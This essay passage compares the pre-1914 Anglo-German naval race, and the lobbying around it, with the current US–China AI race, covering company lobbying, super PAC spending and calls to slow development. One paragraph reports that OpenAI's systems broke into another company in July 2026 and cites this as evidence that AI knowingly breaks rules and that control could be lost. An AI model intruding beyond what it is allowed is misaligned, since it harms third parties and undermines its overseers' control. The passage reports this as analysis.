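Anger about the new taxes and the price of food helped the Social Democrats in the election of January 1912, when they won about a third of the vote and some 110 seats, up from 43. If Berghahn is right that the fleet was meant to contain socialism, by then it was having nearly the opposite effect, because the taxes that paid for it gave the party one of its best arguments.

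The result did not stop the next amendment, which the new Reichstag passed in May. Nearly all the middle-class parties voted for it and the Social Democrats voted against. It funded three battleships and more crews, though Churchill's figures for new ships leave out the crews. It was still a good deal less than Tirpitz had wanted, and spending on new construction fell by 6 per cent over the next two years. The Navy League kept growing in these years, so if it had been setting the level of spending, spending should have risen too.

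The army replaced the navy as the priority for new military spending. The Reichstag passed an army bill alongside the naval amendment in 1912, and a far bigger one in 1913 that added more than 100,000 men. To pay for the 1913 bill, it approved a one-off property levy of about a billion marks. The Social Democrats voted against the troop increase but for the levy, because it fell on the rich. Money could therefore be found for the army, since parties that had refused an inheritance tax in 1909, when much of the need was naval, accepted a direct tax on wealth four years later. Many Conservatives nevertheless fought a second, permanent property tax to the end.

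The Balkan war that broke out in October 1912 helped the critics who wanted the money spent on the army, because it weakened Turkey and left Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, with stronger enemies to its south. Russia was rearming too. Keim's Army League was campaigning hard in the same months, so domestic pressure can't be ruled out for the army either. But Krupp sold to both services and the Kaiser was fond of both, and the most obvious change was in the danger on land.

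## Comparing the naval race with the race to build advanced AI

Since about 2017, American politicians and technology executives have described artificial intelligence (AI) development as a race against China. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most capable people, followed by superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any person. Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. In *The Free Press* he names the leading companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, all American.

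### Who has drawn the comparison

Writers on AI mention the naval race only occasionally. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) cites the dreadnought as a classic case of a technology that set off an arms race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the technology industry. They compare it to past cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in competition exaggerated foreign dangers, citing Jack Snyder, whose theory of logrolling drew on the German fleet.

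AI is more often compared with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews this work and finds that scholars mostly reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI has many uses and is not a specific weapon. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) summarises a similar argument by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who adds that military spending on AI is growing far more slowly than spending does in a real arms race. The same paper points out that arms races are most dangerous between countries that are already rivals, as the United States and China are.

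The analogy with the naval race is useful for deciding what to check about AI companies, such as whether their lobbying began before the rival did anything, and whether it changed the size of a programme or only who got the work. It can't show that these companies behave as Krupp or Vickers did.

### What the companies say about China

The fullest account of how companies have used the AI race is Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu. It is based on a paper she wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, and two others. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every proposal. It gave beating China as the reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and relax copyright limits on training data. Meta funded the American Edge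 Project, an advocacy group that ran advertisements about the race in 2025. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests on powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".

Defence suppliers used the argument too. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company had won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* estimates that American companies spent $471 billion on AI between 2013 and 2024, and Chinese companies $119 billion. Wang may have been counting government money, but the two figures give opposite impressions of who is behind, as the ironclad counts of 1884 did.

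American alarm about Chinese AI followed a real Chinese move, the State Council's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, but American companies also had their own reasons to raise it. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions from the government to keep up. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competitors while they were questioning him about a Facebook data scandal, so the prospect of regulation prompted his warning.

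In January 2025, on his first day in office, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, later said that R1 showed the president had been right. R1 can hardly have been the reason for the revocation, because no one had yet had time to absorb its release. McKenna similarly found a new justification for his eight dreadnoughts in July 1909, after his original reason had weakened.

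The companies also draw opposite conclusions from the same threat. Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls such limits "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology. According to Phenomenal World (2025), American technology firms had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls and were looking abroad. The government has since let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China with conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that Washington has not consistently been racing. Each company's advice suits its business, since tighter limits would leave Anthropic's Chinese rivals with fewer chips and looser limits would let Nvidia sell more. This is good evidence that interests affect the advice, but it doesn't show how dangerous China is.

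Transformer is not neutral either, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has close links with Anthropic and funded some of the research groups behind the Biden administration's chip controls. The article discloses this and criticises those groups too, which makes it more believable. Liu also accepts that some people who talk about the race sincerely believe in it.

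### The reply that the danger is real

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that the race for global dominance began as a fiction, which Western companies promote and benefit from. He argues that the companies are mainly racing each other. Liu's evidence for this includes China's AI+ Initiative, the country's most detailed plan for the technology. It never mentions AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. China's latest five-year plan mentions general AI only cautiously. Colin Kahl's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) and Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) also reject the idea of a single finish line.

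The opposing argument doesn't depend on China wanting AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and the same Alexandr Wang, starts from a world without a central authority, in which states compete for security. A state worried about its security would watch a rival's AI even if the rival only wanted better factories. Charles Ferguson's *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) argues that AI is about to reorder the sources of military power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the case more dramatically in *Situational Awareness* (2024), writing that the survival of the free world was at stake. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

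Wang and Aschenbrenner could still be right even though they profit from the danger they describe. Trevor Dawson of Vickers also had a stake in the scare of 1909, yet his reports on the German yards were fairly honest. China is also investing in AI. According to Al Majalla, it was reported in 2026 to be preparing a five-year, $295 billion programme for AI infrastructure. That weakens the claim that Beijing is not trying to compete, though a government that only wanted AI in its factories would need data centres too.

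The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China favours arms control for AI because it plans to cheat while Americans obey the rules. The Admiralty distrusted Tirpitz for much the same reason in 1909, although Germany's assurance about when its ships would be finished turned out to be close to the truth.

The two governments can also create the race they fear. Rhodium Group describes a cycle in which American technology controls and China's responses each provoke stronger measures from the other side. A Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference in 2025 complained that the opening of the American Action Plan, which describes a race for "global dominance", had made it harder to argue for safety rules in China. If American companies helped produce that language, some of the Chinese reaction is a response to American lobbying, just as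 French and Russian shipbuilding after 1889 was partly a response to campaigners in London.

### Data centres and idle plant

AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. The data centres lose money if nobody uses them, as the British gun shops did without naval orders. If McNeill's loop applies to AI, some of these companies will turn to the government for work.

So far the government has been a small customer. By Al Majalla's figures, private investment in American AI was nearly $300 billion in 2025, while directly obligated federal AI contracts passed $7 billion in 2026. The years differ, but private investment was about 40 times larger. The Reichstag and the Commons voted on ships, but no committee of Congress decides each year how many data centres to build. AI companies can build without asking Congress for money, and they lobby mostly about permits, electricity,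 copyright and freedom from state laws. In Richardson's equation, this lobbying is an attempt to reduce the term that slows the build-up.

Krupp could have survived if Germany had built a smaller fleet, because arms made up less than half of its sales, and the AI companies could do without Pentagon contracts if enough ordinary customers pay. But the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them patronage from their own government and potentially from others.

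The danger of a closer tie would grow if private demand fell short. In a Chatham House paper, *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, Bego (2026) traces a boom in technology with both civil and military uses and the rise of "patriotic tech", and considers worries that AI companies are overvalued. If the market fell, military contracts would be an obvious way to use the data centres' spare capacity, and the argument about China could already be used to justify them. That hasn't happened on a large scale. In October 2026 progressives in the House introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies, but *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) notes that nobody had formally proposed one.

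### Campaign money on both sides

The AI industry has spent heavily on American elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, supports light federal regulation. It and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of that year, according to NOTUS (2026), and its main donors included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The opposing network, Public First, supports stricter rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to its nonprofit arm, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

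Public First, the network asking for more regulation, spent more than Leading the Future. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts their spending at over $63 million and at least $54 million, respectively. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed won in November 2026. Leading the Future had 41 winners among its 48 candidates, with two races still undecided, but many of its candidates held safe seats and had little record on AI. A high success rate means little if the candidates would have won anyway. The same problem applies to the candidates of the British Navy League's Worcester branch in 1900.

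Both networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. If the figures are right, nearly twice as much AI money was spent for him as against him. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) attributes his loss to the technology industry's money, but voters may simply have preferred his opponent.

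After the primaries the industry became cautious, which Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributes to a backlash in both parties. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing Sledge's analysis, reports that the two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races. The biggest exception was South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent between $4 million and $5 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that she lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Democrats did well almost everywhere on election night, so her loss can't be attributed to AI alone.

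These records are better than anything historians have for Krupp and the German Navy League, but they still have gaps. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm doesn't have to name its donors. According to Bot Mutiny, the network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks the disclosure rules.

AI companies' election spending may matter less than the fear it creates. Fortune (2026) found in June that the companies had got very little for their money across 35 elections. But a critic quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* thought the real aim was to frighten members of Congress out of proposing AI rules. If that worked, campaign filings would not show it, because the result would be bills that nobody introduced.

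### A public without a league

AI seems to have no equivalent of the German Navy League, with its mass membership. The American Edge Project and Leading the Future speak for donors and don't depend on small subscriptions from many members. The groups on the other side also rely mostly on large gifts.

Navy leagues campaigned openly for ships, but AI groups have rarely mentioned AI in their advertisements, according to Political Bytes (2026), and have talked about immigration and health care instead. One reason is probably that AI is unpopular. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Berghahn argued that a fleet could rally German voters behind the Kaiser, but a politician who tried to rally Americans behind data centres in 2026 would have been taking a risk. Democrats in Texas, Ohio and Wisconsin won by campaigning against data centres.

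It is less clear how many votes AI decided. The Daily Caller News Foundation cites exit polling in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice. HR NEWS reported just before the election that voters did not rank AI high among the issues deciding their votes. Both can be true, because people asked directly about an issue tend to call it important. People who expect harm from AI, or resent a data centre's effect on electricity bills, also do not necessarily want research to slow down.

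The AI industry's money may have helped its opponents. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the spending made AI a more visible issue for voters, and Bores said much the same after his defeat. Krupp's open involvement had similarly handicapped the German Navy League.

### Companies that asked to go slower

In July 2026 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between governments. Altman said he agreed. The naval race has no obvious parallel. Arms makers complained about prices, inspections and lack of orders, but none of the big firms seems to have asked its government to slow battleship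 construction because the ships were too dangerous.

There are reasons to think the alarm is sincere. Rendall and colleagues cite reports from OpenAI and outside evaluators that OpenAI's systems broke into another company in July 2026. They take this as evidence that AI already knowingly breaks rules to reach its goals, and they fear that people could lose control of more capable systems. Battleships could sink or explode, but they posed no such risk because they could not pursue aims of their own. The employees who signed were also in a good position to know the technology, and some presumably owned shares that would lose value if development slowed.

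Calls to slow down can still serve the companies that make them. Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead of most competitors in 2026, and an agreement that held everyone to the same pace would help keep them ahead. Rich companies can also pay for evaluators more easily than small ones. In 1912, Britain wanted a limit that would have preserved its own lead, and Tirpitz refused it. Amodei has long supported limits on chips for China, so Beijing might see a jointly agreed slowdown much as Tirpitz saw Britain's proposal.

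Zuckerberg disagreed with Amodei. A few days after Amodei's essay, he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, though he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety. In an August essay he had praised "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Meta was trailing the leaders, so his position suits its interests about as well as Amodei's suits Anthropic's. This is suggestive, but we can't tell from it what either man believes.

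Political spending is a better test of a company's position than its statements. Anthropic had paid for a campaign for stricter rules months before Amodei's essay. OpenAI's record is less consistent. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, the network fighting such rules, although the money was their own, not the company's. In September, Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, which cited the New York Times. He may have changed his mind about regulation or noticed that the public had turned against the industry.

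Amodei's proposals would also hurt the industry less than they seem to. NDTV Profit calls both networks "unabashed promoters of AI", and neither side in the elections campaigned to stop building it. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Altman asked Congress in May 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Whatever his motive, his position had really changed by the autumn of 2026, when he was agreeing that the pace itself was a problem.

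### Trump's refusal and the language of prestige

Trump rejected the calls within days. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that America was "leading China, and all others". According to the New York Times report they cite, he also said that a smart president was all anyone needed to rein in AI. His administration's Action Plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race".

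Language like this treats AI as a matter of national rank, as many people treated battle fleets before 1914. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a study of the Cold War space race that also stresses prestige and suggests parallels with the rivalry between America and China. A government that mainly wants to be first has little use for a slowdown, even if its leading companies ask for one. This is almost the reverse of 1900, when the German government had to draw firms into building warships.

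Trump's advisers had ties to the industry. Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz and Michael Kratsios a managing director at Scale AI. They had moved from firms into government, the reverse of the former officers who joined Vickers and Coventry. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and others each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. But his refusal can't have been simply a favour to the industry, because Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for the opposite. If lobbying mattered, it was lobbying by the companies and investors that disagreed with those two.

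### Many uses, and firms that build for themselves

The Admiralty's forecast for 1912 was badly wrong, even though fleets were fairly easy to count. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A company therefore has more room to exaggerate a Chinese lead than Mulliner had, and a government that wants to check the claim has no equivalent of shipyard slips to inspect.

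Because AI has many uses, a rule that restrains it also holds back medicine, software and office work, so officials in either country have an economic reason to refuse it. OpenAI, in a document on international security, argues that general advances have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. Its example is the marine chronometer, which was made for merchant shipping and transformed naval war. If the chronometer is the right naval comparison for AI, the dreadnought is a misleading one, because it had no commercial use.

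The last difference is that the AI companies are in the race themselves. Krupp made guns for the German navy but did not operate its ships, and it had to accept the slower building schedule of 1912. AI companies keep their best systems and use them, including to write software for the next ones, so winning would give them the technology itself as well as a contract. Krupp and Dillingen could stop competing and charge the same price, whereas each AI company has to worry that another will build advanced AI first. The race between the companies could therefore continue even if Washington and Beijing reached an agreement, and it has no schedule that a parliament could vote to reduce.
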